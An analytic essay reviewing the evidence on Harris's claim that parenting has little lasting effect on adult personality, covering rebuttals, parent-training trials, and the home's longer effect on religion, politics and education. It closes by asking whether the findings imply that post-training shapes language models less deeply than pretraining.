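Harris could not prove that parents have no effect, but she argued that she did not have to. *Is It True That Parenting Has No Influence on Children's Adult Personalities?* (Harris, 1999) describes zero parental influence as a null hypothesis, an assumption that researchers should keep until the evidence forces them to give it up. In her view, psychologists had instead assumed that parents matter and demanded that doubters prove otherwise.

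Harris saw only three "slim hopes" for parental influence. Parents might matter in the families that researchers rarely reach, their effects might be too small or subtle to measure, or their effects might be completely unpredictable. She thought unpredictable effects could hardly be called influence. For example, if lying to a child is as likely as telling the truth to make the child honest, knowing this doesn't help a parent raise an honest child.

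Harris was right that the burden of proof should not fall only on skeptics. But a null hypothesis is a starting assumption, and failing to reject it does not make it true. Her 1995 article had gone further and concluded that parents have no effect. The sibling correlations fit a C of 0.04 and a C of zero equally well, so they cannot show whether parents have a small effect or none.

### Kagan on better homes

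The Harvard psychologist Jerome Kagan, who studied timid and bold children, debated Harris in the online magazine *Slate* (Harris and Kagan, 1998, *The Nature of Nurture*). His best evidence comes from children who moved to much better homes. Michel Schiff and colleagues compared French working-class children whom upper-middle-class families had adopted early with siblings who had stayed behind. *Contemporary Research on Parenting* (Collins, Maccoby and colleagues, 2000) reports that the 20 adopted children averaged 14 IQ points higher, and that the siblings who stayed were four times as likely to fail at school. Kagan also cited war orphans whose intense anxiety eased after nurturing families adopted them.

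Harris replied that the French children had gained middle-class neighborhoods, schools and friends along with their new parents. She said that to find out which of these matters, researchers need cases where the home and the neighborhood do not match. She pointed to children from poor, fatherless homes. Those who lived in middle-class neighborhoods were no more aggressive than the children around them, while those in poor neighborhoods were very aggressive.

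Harris's objection to the French study is sound, but her own example, like the research she criticizes, does not rule out genetic differences. A poor single mother who manages to live in a middle-class neighborhood may pass on different genes from one who does not. Harris did not answer the point about war orphans. Like the Romanian adoptees, they show that a good home can help after severe hardship, which is compatible with her claim about ordinary families.

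Kagan then cited Warsaw, where the authorities rebuilding the city after the war deliberately housed families of different backgrounds in the same buildings. The children shared schools and playgrounds, yet their abilities varied with family background. Harris answered that she had never said peer groups make their members identical. The result cannot show that parents' teaching matters, since educated parents also pass on their genes, but it suggests that sharing schools and playgrounds has a limited effect on ability.

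Kagan's most damaging objection was that he knew of no study showing that peers shape major personality traits, though he thought they influence clothes, musical taste and dialect. Harris conceded that her theory was speculative but said her case against parental influence did not depend on it.

### Maccoby on homes that make siblings different

Maccoby, whose 1983 review was Harris's starting point, did not accept Harris's conclusion. Maccoby (2000) argues in *Parenting and Its Effects on Children* that a home can affect children strongly even when C is zero. If every poor family had two children and poverty harmed exactly one of them, poverty would be a serious risk to children but would not make siblings alike.

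The arithmetic supports her. Let a proportion p of families be poor, and let poverty lower a trait by d standard deviations in one child of each poor family. The average child in a poor family is then d/2 worse off. Poverty's contribution to the covariance between siblings, which measures how far their scores go together, is

−p² × d² ÷ 4

If p is 0.2 and d is 1, poverty lowers the trait by an average of 0.5 standard deviations but contributes −0.01 to the covariance.

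But this works only because harm to one child guarantees that the other escapes. Suppose instead that each child in a poor family has an even chance of being harmed, whatever happens to the other. The contribution becomes

p × (1 − p) × (d ÷ 2)²

which is 0.04 with the same numbers. Siblings' different reactions are therefore not enough to hide the average effect of a home. For that, they have to offset each other. This may happen in some families, for example if one child takes a job when the father loses his and the other then feels free to stay out with friends, but there is no obvious reason why it should happen in most.

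Harris replies with the example of identical twins who are both born fearful. If their mother is good at making fearful children bolder, she will presumably use her method on both, and both should become bolder. To explain a C of zero, we would have to suppose that her method works on one twin and fails or backfires on the other. The reply is persuasive against large, dependable effects but leaves room for small ones.

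Maccoby also objects that when an irritable child provokes harsh treatment, twin studies count that treatment as a genetic effect, although the parent took part in it. Thomas O'Connor and colleagues studied this process in adopted children. Those whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behavior received more negative treatment from their adoptive parents. But the children's genetic risk did not account for most of the link between negative parenting and behavior problems, so the parenting may have had an effect of its own.

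Harris agrees that such reactions count mostly as genetic. Maccoby's point is therefore still a valid warning about heritability, because a parent who refused to be provoked might change the outcome. It does less to explain why adoptive siblings are so different, since parents who stay calm with one child probably stay calm with the next.

Each side also claims support from a large study by David Reiss and colleagues, who followed 720 pairs of adolescent siblings for three years and used observers as well as questionnaires. Harris reports that genes accounted for virtually all the correlations between parents' behavior and how the adolescents turned out, a result that shocked Reiss. Maccoby answers that the design mixed up genes and treatment, because the least related siblings, the stepsiblings, also received the most different parenting. This is a reasonable criticism of the exact figures,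 but it does not make the study evidence that parents matter.

Harris's last argument, which she made in an interview with Scientific American, concerns changes that affect all families at once, which sibling studies miss. Over two generations, parents came to hit their children less and to praise and hug them more, yet she saw no sign that adults had become happier, more self-confident or less aggressive. If parents mattered as much as people think, she argued, such a large change should have had visible results. But schools, work, family size and much else changed over the same period, and any of these could have hidden a benefit.

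### Collins and Vandell on effects that depend on the child

The main academic reply to Harris came from Collins and colleagues, who agree that older research exaggerated what parents can do and often ignored genes. They mainly argue that the same treatment affects different children differently, so averaging over all children hides the effect. Grazyna Kochanska found that gentle discipline helped fearful young children develop a conscience, while bolder children did better with a responsive mother and a close bond. In a Swedish study of adoptees whose birth parents had criminal records, 12% of those adopted into well-functioning homes committed petty crimes as adults, compared with 40% of those adopted into troubled ones.

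Their animal evidence is relevant to Harris's claim about settings. Stephen Suomi gave nervous infant rhesus monkeys to calm foster mothers for six months, then moved them into a large group of peers and unrelated adults. The fostered monkeys rose to the top of the group, while nervous infants raised by nervous mothers coped badly. The effects of early mothering carried over to a new social setting in these monkeys, though they may not in humans.

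Harris gives several reasons to doubt that such effects explain much in people. Identical twins have the same genes, so different reactions to the same parents cannot explain why they differ. Researchers have also found few interactions between genes and upbringing that replicate. Plomin and colleagues ran hundreds of tests for these interactions in an adoption study and found about as many as chance would produce. The Swedish comparison is between different families, which probably differed in their neighborhoods too. Kochanska tested children in an unfamiliar laboratory with their mothers nearby, where Harris would expect them to fall back on habits from home.

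The point about identical twins is correct, but it shows only that such interactions do not contribute to the non-shared environment. Collins and colleagues can still reply that twin studies count these interactions in the genetic share. The poor replication record is a more serious problem for them.

Deborah Vandell, a developmental psychologist, published a critique in 2000, and Harris replied in the same issue of the journal. Vandell objected that Harris was attacking a straw man, because no serious researcher believes parenting has the same effect on every child. She also argued that genes can account for part of a correlation without ruling out an effect of parents, and that friends, siblings and teachers matter alongside parents.

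Harris replied that she had never accused psychologists of thinking all children react alike. She was rejecting the belief that the family is generally the most important influence. She conceded Vandell's point that correlations cannot prove the absence of an effect, and returned to the burden of proof. On friends, she cited a study by Catherine Bagwell and colleagues in which acceptance by classmates predicted how well people were doing as adults, while having a close friend mainly predicted good relations with their families. That supports her distinction between groups and individual relationships, but likable children may be accepted at ten and successful at 25 for the same genetic reasons.

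### Trials that train parents

The best way to settle much of this is to train some parents, chosen at random, and compare their children with those of untrained parents, because random assignment makes the two groups genetically alike on average. Harris predicted that training parents would improve children's behavior at home but not at school.

Marion Forgatch and David DeGarmo ran the trial that both sides cite most. They recruited recently separated mothers with sons in the first three grades, trained 153 of them in discipline and encouragement, and left 85 as a control group. The sons received no treatment. After 12 months, the trained mothers were less coercive than the control mothers. But teachers, who did not know which group each boy was in, rated the boys in both groups the same.

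Collins and colleagues nevertheless count the trial as evidence of parental influence, because the boys whose mothers improved most also improved most at school. Harris rightly objects that this comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. Mothers who respond well to training may differ from those who don't, genetically or otherwise, and so may their sons. But the trial was too small to show that the training had no effect at school. With groups of 153 and 85, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.26 standard deviations either way, so a worthwhile improvement could have gone undetected.

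In 2009, however, Forgatch, Gerald Patterson and colleagues published a nine-year follow-up in which the sons of the trained mothers showed less delinquency, according to both teachers' reports and arrest records. This counts against Harris's prediction, since neither teachers nor police were observing the boys at home. The training may have worked partly by keeping the boys away from delinquent friends, in which case the parents still caused the effect, though partly through the boys' peers.

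Other trials had mixed results. Rex Forehand, who spent years teaching parents to manage disobedient children, wrote with Michelle Wierson in 1994 that the children improved at home but that research had been unable to show any change at school. Philip and Carolyn Cowan had better results with 16 weeks of discussion groups for parents whose children were about to start kindergarten. Children whose parents were in groups that emphasized effective parenting later did better at school than children whose parents were in groups that didn't, and Collins and colleagues report that the advantage remained six years later, at age ten. Harris doubts this result because it rests on the same kind of analysis she criticized in Forgatch's trial.

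Programs for children don't usually produce lasting benefits. Emma Hart, Drew Bailey and colleagues combined 86 randomized trials of educational programs in a 2024 meta-analysis. Over the first six to twelve months, effects on social and emotional skills faded about as much as effects on cognitive skills. After one to two years, both had faded further, and the effects on social and emotional skills had, if anything, faded more.

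Fade-out fits Harris's view that children adapt to their current setting. But a program that lasts a few months is a weak test of parenting that stays much the same for 18 years. The Romanian trial of foster care, which replaced the whole home rather than adding a few lessons, still had an effect in adolescence. None of these trials shows how parent training affects adult personality, so they cannot settle Harris's question.

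### Peers by the same standard

Harris asked researchers to control for genes, rule out reverse causation and measure behavior outside the setting where it was learned. She acknowledged that much of the evidence for peer influence fails these tests. Friends resemble each other mainly because people choose friends like themselves. Collins and colleagues add that parents affect which friends their children choose, and that peers tend to influence everyday behavior and passing attitudes more than lasting traits.

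She relied instead on a few stronger studies. In the Robbers Cave experiment, Muzafer Sherif and colleagues randomly divided 22 similar boys at a summer camp into two groups. One group prided itself on toughness, the other gave up swearing because its rivals swore, and the two soon became hostile to each other. The experiment rules out genetic differences as the main cause, but it shows only how the boys behaved at camp, and Harris's own argument about settings means we can't assume they took that behavior home.

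Thomas Kindermann followed children in fourth and fifth grade as they moved between cliques during a school year. Their interest in schoolwork rose when they joined a more studious clique and fell when they joined a less studious one. Harris notes that neither their intelligence nor their parents' attitudes were likely to have changed in so short a time. But the children's own interests could have changed, and a child who is already losing interest in school may look for friends who feel the same.

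Harris's best evidence on personality itself was a 1957 study of boys who matured early or late. The late developers had been smaller than their classmates throughout childhood, which usually means lower status. They almost caught up in height, but as adults they were more impulsive, touchier and less poised. Harris called for someone to repeat the study. Genes that delay growth might also affect temperament, so even this result is open to the objection she makes to research on parents.

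Twin and adoption studies provide another test. Siblings usually share a neighborhood and often a school, and twins often share friends. If neighborhoods and schools strongly affected personality, they would make siblings alike, and C would be large. A C as small as 0.04 therefore limits how strong these influences can be, just as it limits how strong the influence of parents can be.

Harris offers three answers. One is that most studies draw their families from a single culture, so what all its peer groups teach adds nothing to the variance. Another is that rivalry at home may make siblings less alike, cancelling out the similarity they acquire outside. Both are possible, but defenders of parental influence can make the same arguments equally well.

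Her third answer, which is stronger, is that siblings in the same school, and even twins in the same group of friends, can have different status and reputations. These differences would add to the non-shared environment, which still has lasting variance to explain. But the effect of status would have to be large. If half of the variance in status lies within pairs of identical twins, a difference of one standard deviation in status would have to change a trait by √(0.25 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.7 standard deviations, to account for the whole lasting quarter of the trait's variance. The corresponding figure for mothers' affection and conscientiousness was 0.13. Even if status explained only a fifth of that lasting quarter, the effect would have to be about 0.3.

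A study that measured the status of identical twins over several years of school should be able to detect effects of that size. Harris wrote in 2000 that nobody had done such a study, and in the interview *Children Don't Do Things Half Way*, she called her theory of personality development "still largely untested."

Peer influence has better support for particular kinds of behavior. Adolescent delinquency is one of the few outcomes on which the shared environment has a substantial effect, and David Rowe found that siblings were most alike in it when they were close in age and spent a lot of time together. Having the same friends would explain this, though siblings may also lead each other into trouble. Rowe also concluded that having friends who smoke affects whether adolescents try cigarettes, while genes affect whether they become addicted.

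## Beliefs, allegiances and schooling, where upbringing leaves a longer mark

Most of the evidence that growing up together makes adults barely more alike is about temperament, meaning how anxious, sociable or orderly people are. People also differ in the language they speak, their religion, their politics and whether they went to college, and the shared environment (C) affects several of these much more than it affects personality.

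Native language is the clearest case. Children speak the language of the place where they grow up, as the baby adopted from Korea does. *Heritability* notes that the heritability of native language worldwide is therefore zero, so C must be close to 1. Regional accents usually last for life too, but children pick them up mostly from other children, so parents influence them mainly by choosing where to live. That influence still counts toward C, because siblings usually grow up in the same place.

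### Which church and which party

*Heritability* cites two findings that the shared environment strongly affects allegiance. Eaves and colleagues found this in 1990 for religious affiliation, meaning which religion a person belongs to. Hatemi and McDermott found it in 2012 for identification with a political party, but not for overall ideology, meaning how liberal or conservative a person is. Both big American parties are broad enough that people can stay in the one they grew up with and still find a wing that suits their views.

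Evidence from adoptive families makes the contrast between party and ideology less clear. Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied seven attitudes in 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the attitudes, both parents influenced their children through the environment as well as through genes. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while the environment parents provided mattered most for egalitarianism and political orientation. If "political orientation" means roughly what Hatemi and McDermott mean by ideology, the two results disagree.

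Twin studies can underestimate C because of non-additive genetic effects, or overestimate it when spouses resemble each other. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which partners' political values correlated at 0.58. Neither problem affects how alike unrelated children in an adoptive home are, so the adoption result deserves more weight, although 394 families are too few to rank seven attitudes with much confidence.

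### After people leave home

In *Stability and Change in Religiousness During Emerging Adulthood* (2008), Koenig, McGue and Iacono studied female twins in Minnesota. They tested one group at 14 and 18 and another at 20 and 25, with between 226 and 249 complete pairs at each age. They asked nine questions on topics such as prayer, attendance at services and the importance of religion in daily life.

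| Age | Correlation of identical twins | Correlation of fraternal twins | Genetic share | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 18 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

At 14, identical twins were no more alike in religiousness than fraternal twins, so nearly all of their likeness came from the home. By 25, genes accounted for more of it than the home did. If C is the share of variation due to the shared home, the effect of a one standard deviation difference between homes is √C. A home one standard deviation more religious than average therefore makes a 14-year-old about 0.86 standard deviations more religious, and a 25-year-old about 0.55. For a personality trait with a C of 0.04, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

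The estimate for 25-year-olds is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.49, and Falconer's formula gives a C of only 0.03 from the correlations at that age. The published figure is probably higher because the model fits the data from ages 20 and 25 together. In 2005, Koenig, McGue and two colleagues reported on 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs of men with an average age of 33. C was 0.18 for how religious the men were at the time and 0.56 for how religious they remembered being as adolescents. The home's effect on religiousness therefore seems to shrink a good deal but not disappear.

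Churchgoing loses its connection with the home sooner. According to Koenig and colleagues, C for attendance at services had fallen to zero by age 20. About 45% of the younger group attended less often at 18 than at 14, and only 10% attended more often. Yet only 8.6% of women reported no religious affiliation at 25, compared with 2.6% of the 14-year-olds. Many of them evidently stopped going to church but still called themselves Christians.

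Political attitudes change in a similar way. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, combined data on twins followed through childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins. Between the ages of 9 and 17, the shared home's influence grew markedly and genes had no detectable influence. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among twins who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable through adulthood. *Great minds think different* gives the usual interpretation, that people who live on their own can seek out surroundings that suit their inborn dispositions. But people leave home as they get older, and those who leave early may differ from those who stay, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from leaving.

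A recent German study did not find this pattern. Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27, including many of the twins' parents and other siblings. The attitudes they measured included authoritarianism, a preference for order, obedience and established customs. They expected genetic influence to grow with age, but it did not change significantly. Instead, an environmental influence that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings grew from negligible at 15 to significant among the adults. According to PsyPost, the researchers suspect that twins talk about politics more, with friends and with each other, once they are old enough to vote.

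An ordinary twin study would have counted this influence as part of C, and readers might have taken it for a lasting effect of the parents. It more likely comes from having a twin, since the same parents also raised the other siblings. Estimates of C for politics and religion based only on twins may therefore overstate the effect of the home.

### How far people go in school

*Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* (Silventoinen, Jelenkovic and colleagues, 2020) pooled data on 193,518 twins from 16 countries, all aged 25 or older. Genetic differences accounted for 43% of the variance in years of education and the shared environment for 31%. The shared environment explained more of the variance among women (36%) than among men (26%).

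Similarity between spouses probably inflates C for education too. *Conventional twin studies overestimate the environmental differences between families* cites a Norwegian estimate that the genes affecting attainment correlate at 0.67 between siblings, rather than the usual 0.5. The gap between the identical and fraternal correlations is then about a third of the genetic share (A), so researchers should triple the gap instead of doubling it. In the German families, the correlation was 0.77 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. Doubling the gap gives A = 0.34 and C = 0.43, while tripling it gives A = 0.51 and C = 0.26.

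Wolfram and Morris, who carried out that study, also got 0.26 with a model that included the twins' parents and siblings. Only 0.10 was common to all the children in a family, and the other 0.16 was specific to twins. They found that the parents' own education had no environmental effect on how far their children went in school. They also report that when Silventoinen and colleagues corrected for similarity between spouses in 23,705 of their families, C fell to zero. That correction may go too far, because it assumes that spouses are alike partly for genetic reasons, and some couples may be alike only because they come from the same social circles.

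Studies that include unrelated siblings avoid this difficulty. In 2020, Anderson and colleagues found that in adoptive families, the shared family environment (C) explained a substantial share of the variance in college attainment, similar to the share explained by genes. Nielsen and Roos (2010) used Add Health, an American survey that covers six kinds of sibling pairs, from identical twins to unrelated children. They attributed 23% of the variance in attainment to genes and a larger share to the shared family environment. In Sweden, Liao and colleagues found that people adopted out of troubled families got more education than the siblings who stayed behind. The adopted siblings' children also tended to do better than their cousins.

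These results suggest that 0.31 is too high an estimate of the home's contribution to education, but they also make a C of zero unlikely.

### Why these effects last

*Heritability* offers three explanations, each suited to different outcomes. One is that upbringing sets a default. A child raised as a Catholic or a Democrat starts out with that label, and many people never have a strong reason to change it. This would explain why the Minnesota women gave up churchgoing more readily than their affiliation, since going to church takes effort every week, unlike keeping a label.

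Upbringing can also make people aware of options they would otherwise never have considered. The essay's example is Churubusco, a small Indiana town where about one in 100,000 Americans lives. People who grew up there are far more likely than others to live there as adults, because they know the town and would find it easy to move back. Unusual hobbies and careers may run in adoptive families for the same reason. *It Runs in the Family* (Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren, 2017) found that the adoptive home strongly affects whether Swedish adoptees run for political office, and points to parents as role models.

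Even an enormous effect of this kind can look small as a share of variance. Suppose one child in 100,000 grows up in Churubusco, and each of them has a 20% chance of living there as an adult, which is 20,000 times the national average. If adoptive siblings decide independently where to live, their correlation for living in the town is about 0.2², or 0.04, no larger than a typical C for personality.

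This would also explain why upbringing leaves less of a mark on personality. People have countless chances to try being talkative, dishonest or vain, and they keep doing what suits them, so parents can show them little that they would not discover themselves. The essay also applies the idea to birth order. In a survey of one niche online community, 72% of the respondents with exactly one sibling were the older child, although birth order hardly affects personality. The author suggests that younger children copy their older siblings' more ordinary interests and so have less time to discover unusual ones. But he came up with this explanation after seeing the result, so the survey is not an independent test of it.

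Upbringing may have a longer effect on schooling simply because of timing. Most people decide whether to apply to college while they still live with their parents, who may also offer to pay. A degree lasts for life, even if the parents' influence ends when their child leaves home.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by seeing what happens when circumstances change. Suppose a country's main parties collapse and new ones replace them. Adoptive siblings should tend to choose the same new parties if their home shaped their political views, but scatter among them if it gave them only a label. To test whether knowing about an option is what matters, a researcher could introduce randomly chosen teenagers to local politics and see whether this narrows the gap between politicians' children and everyone else. A politician's child may also benefit from the parent's contacts, and the experiment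 would not remove that advantage.

If timing explains the effect on schooling, adoptive siblings should resemble each other in whether they enroll at 18 but much less in whether they take a degree at 35. The effect should also be larger where families have to pay tuition. Silventoinen and colleagues expected such differences between regions, but C was 0.35 in Europe and 0.32 in North America and Australia. This is only weak evidence against tuition fees as the main cause, because fees also differ between countries within each region.

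### Where moral values fit

Moral values could resemble either temperament or allegiance. A woman may keep her promises because she is conscientious by nature, or because her church teaches her to. Twin and adoption evidence on this question is limited, and most of it concerns political attitudes with some moral content.

Some of the best evidence comes from the German study, in which Kandler and colleagues measured both authoritarianism and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups in society to rank above others. Parents influenced their children's authoritarianism through both genes and the environment, but had no significant environmental influence on social dominance orientation. The result for authoritarianism fits the sizeable effect of the home on traditionalism in adolescents.

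The result for hierarchy is harder to reconcile with the adoption study by Willoughby and colleagues. In that study, the environment parents provided affected egalitarianism, which is nearly the opposite attitude, more than it affected most other attitudes. The German researchers used only four questions for each attitude, and their hierarchy scale had a reliability of about 0.5, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Their twins were also younger, at 14 to 29, though one would expect parents to have more influence at that age.

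There is even less evidence about kindness and generosity. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, a twin study from 2024, links trust and altruism to some of the same genes as political attitudes and styles of forming close relationships. This genetic overlap does not show how much the home contributes to any of these traits.

People's stated values may also differ from their behavior. The lower rate of criminal convictions among the adopted Swedish siblings suggests that a better home can improve conduct. But those adoptees had moved between very different homes, and convictions depend on neighborhoods and policing as well as character.

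Views about obedience, tradition and religious duty are probably partly like allegiances, while honesty and kindness, which every child has many chances to try, are probably more like temperament. To find out, researchers would need to measure how honestly and generously adoptive siblings behave as adults, long after leaving home.

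## The argument from parenting to post-training

Comparisons between raising a child and building an intelligent machine go back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. As Drechsler and Plump (2026) recount in *Formal Raising*, Turing thought that three things produce an adult mind: its initial state, its education and its other experience. Behavioral geneticists have since found that the home in which a child gets much of its education explains little of the variance in adult personality. Applied to language models, this finding suggests an argument about post-training:

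1. Parents act on a child who already has strong dispositions.
2. Their child-rearing leaves little lasting trace in adult personality.
3. Post-training likewise acts late and briefly, on a model that already has strong dispositions from pretraining.
4. So post-training shapes a model less deeply than pretraining does.

Several authors have made one or more of these claims, but the full chain is a reconstruction. Harris held the second claim in its strongest form. An Econlib post adds that children are easy to change but hard to keep from changing back. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the first two claims for ordinary families.

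The third premise comes from people who study language models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) notes that pretraining supplies the vast majority of the data a model sees, and warns that values added afterward can be "a thin overlay." *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that pretraining drives much of a model's behavior even after several stages of post-training. In an essay that Lockwood quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that models inherit humanlike "personas" from pretraining. A persona is a set of traits and values that a model can express as one consistent speaker.

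In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes calls reinforcement learning from human feedback "just a fine-tuning step" and attributes most of a model's inclinations to pretraining. In this kind of post-training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. Byrnes therefore holds something like all four claims, but he does not infer the last from the first two. He says he doesn't know what human upbringing implies about the risks of AI.

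Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) also reach the conclusion in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They write that pretraining makes the "deepest imprints" on a model, and they compare the usual practice of adding values later to putting lipstick on a pig. But they liken pretraining to a good upbringing and assume that a good upbringing works, which conflicts with the second premise.

Parenting starts at birth and lasts about 18 years, so its weak effect on personality is no evidence that training a model "late and briefly" has a weak effect. Whether post-training is brief also depends on how it is measured. Minder and colleagues pretrained their larger models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then post-trained them on 300,000 conversations. Even at 1,000 tokens each, the conversations would be less than 0.1% of the text. But in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*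 (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that, judging by posts on Twitter, companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He adds that a model learns relatively little from each long attempt at a task, so the extra computing need not mean a deeper change.

### Why parents' influence fades

Byrnes explains the weak effect of parents in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a learner comes to repeat whatever brings reward. He argues that a child's genes build the reward system in the child's brain, and that parents cannot adjust it. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded by each one, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Parents praise the child a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not like the praise. Byrnes compares parents to people hired to play Go against a program that learns from its games. The players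 affect what the program learns, but it doesn't imitate them or do what they want.

Children also keep learning after they leave home, and Byrnes thinks they gradually settle into whatever suits their own reward systems. He allows for exceptions, such as accents and some childhood phobias.

Neither part of this explanation carries over well to post-training. The developer chooses what to reward, and the training algorithm directly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, whose essay Byrnes is answering, write that for AIs "we are the innate reward system." Byrnes isn't sure what that means even for language models, and he points out that human feedback captures the preferences of adults, which differ from the inborn drives that produced them. Still, a developer has more control over a model's rewards than a parent has over a child's.

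A language model's weights also stay the same while people use it, so its old dispositions do not return over years of use. Further training can change the weights, and Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which it eroded a model's good behavior. But further training can push a model in any direction, so it resembles a child growing up and returning to inherited dispositions only if it moves the model back toward what it was like after pretraining.

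### Three ways to match the stages

The argument also depends on which part of a model's training corresponds to genes. Jafari's blog post *Raising AI* calls pretraining "the inherited material" and treats post-training as the stage that teaches a model how to behave. In this analogy, copies of one base model given different post-training are like identical twins raised apart, and should remain much alike. Different base models given the same post-training are like adoptive siblings, and should remain about as different as strangers.

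Byrnes objects that a built-in structure is not pretraining. A convolutional network, whose wiring suits it to images, will do very different things from a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, even after the same training. But choosing the convolutional design is not a form of training. He thinks evolution is more like a search for good designs, learning rules and reward systems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Patel made a similar point to Karpathy, an AI researcher. Evolution has to fit everything into about three gigabytes of DNA, so it passes on a way of learning rather than knowledge.

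Byrnes is right about the mechanism, but the mapping could still give correct predictions. Heritability is a statistic about differences, and pretraining could account for most of the differences between assistants without working at all like DNA. Given Byrnes's objection, though, the findings about people are not a reason to expect that it does.

A second mapping treats pretraining as childhood and the surrounding culture. Parents then correspond to a small part of the pretraining text, and post-training to a later experience, such as a first job or a course of therapy. This mapping undermines the argument, because the finding about parents would apply to part of pretraining, and the evidence that therapy changes adults' personality traits would suggest that post-training can change a model a good deal. Values in the pretraining text might also last longer as allegiances than as temperament,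 as religion and party do in people. And if all companies pretrain on much the same text, that text could give every model its language and most of its manners but explain few of the differences between models.

Patel suggested both mappings to Sutskever, who saw some similarity in each but did not think pretraining has a human analog. He said that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

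In the third mapping, a model's architecture (the design of its network) corresponds to genes, and all of its training corresponds to experience. Scott Viteri takes this view in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* and argues that training data and procedure matter more than architecture. His main reason is that only a narrow range of minds work well, so competent systems tend to form similar concepts. He doubts that GPT-3 would behave very differently from an older type of network trained to predict text equally well. He also writes that reading about ancient Rome is a better way to find out what a chatbot will say about it than studying the chatbot's weights.

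Byrnes replied that a rock raised in a loving family just sits there. When Viteri said he was talking about AIs, Byrnes gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. If it wandered around a family's house until it found a chess set, then played for ten years, it would have the same home as a child but learn only chess. Most children learn to get along with others because they want to play with them, and that desire comes from their own brains.

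These examples show that the right built-in machinery is essential, and Viteri partly concedes this, since he agrees that somebody has to design the learning process. But they do not show that architecture explains why language models differ from one another. Viteri's observation that the most competent AIs all have nearly the same architecture is also weaker evidence than it looks, because something that hardly varies cannot explain much variance, however important it is.

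| Mapping | Counterpart of parenting | What the human findings would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining as genes | Post-training | Copies of one base model stay alike after different post-training |
| Pretraining as childhood and culture | Part of the pretraining text | Values in that text affect allegiances more than temperament, and post-training can still change temperament |
| Architecture as genes | Parts of both stages | Different architectures produce different temperaments from the same training, and neither stage has a built-in advantage |

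Only the first row supports the argument's conclusion. Amodei's view fits none of the rows. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), he places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a model starts from random weights while a newborn's brain already has much of its wiring. He places reinforcement learning there too, so his view has no contrast between an inherited stage and a learned one. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, prefers to drop the comparison with animals. He thinks developers are making something more like ghosts, because they train models to imitate what people have put on the internet.

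### Whether to raise an AI like a child

People who propose giving an AI a good upbringing usually hope, contrary to the argument above, that it will have a deep effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, criticized the idea in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title refers to a science fiction story in which a captain finds the lever that makes an alien ship dematerialize, pries it off, and takes it back to his own ship. Yudkowsky thinks parental kindness is also a lever, and works only because evolution built the machinery behind it.

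Yudkowsky argues that this machinery must be complicated. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs everything an always-furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and a connection from that sense to the fur. Likewise, an AI that becomes kind if its parents are kind would be harder to program than one that is simply kind. An AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would still want paperclips after a loving childhood. He also discusses children who turn a pidgin into a full language, an example Harris used to show the power of peers, and takes it as evidence of how much the brain itself contributes.

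Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to write an AI's humanlike reactions line by line, but language models have since learned many such reactions from human text. His main point still holds, because the effect of kind treatment depends on what is already in the system. In a language model, most of that comes from pretraining.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik is more hopeful. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she argues that caregivers have always had to solve the problem of making new minds that share their values but are free to revise or reject them. Byrnes would give evolution most of the credit. To him, saying that adults shape children into kind people sounds almost as absurd as saying that adults give them four-chambered hearts.

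In one online discussion of the question, a participant guessed that if you paid parents to make their children love playing the piano, about 35% of the children would, compared with 3% normally. He thought that nearly all values are passed on without such effort. Someone replied that developers also control an AI's reward system, which parents do not. People who like the comparison disagree about who the parents are. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, agrees that an AI is more like a child than an enemy but says De Kai picked the wrong parents.

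Aydin and colleagues make the most concrete proposal, which they call model raising. They would rewrite the pretraining text so that a single "I" experiences all of it. For example, the model would learn to predict a passage in which the "I" sits down to read *Moby Dick*, rather than the bare text of the novel. In other passages, the "I" would talk with teachers and relatives, such as a grandfather who explains the benefits of kindness. The material would progress from simple to difficult and reflect the chosen values from the first token.

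Behavioral genetics is a problem for the analogy, because a grandfather's advice is the sort of influence that seems to have little effect on adult temperament. The proposal could still work, since the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to fit the grandfather's words, and no inborn reward system competes with the training. Aydin and colleagues say they try not to rely too much on comparisons with people, although people are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has experience of aligning.

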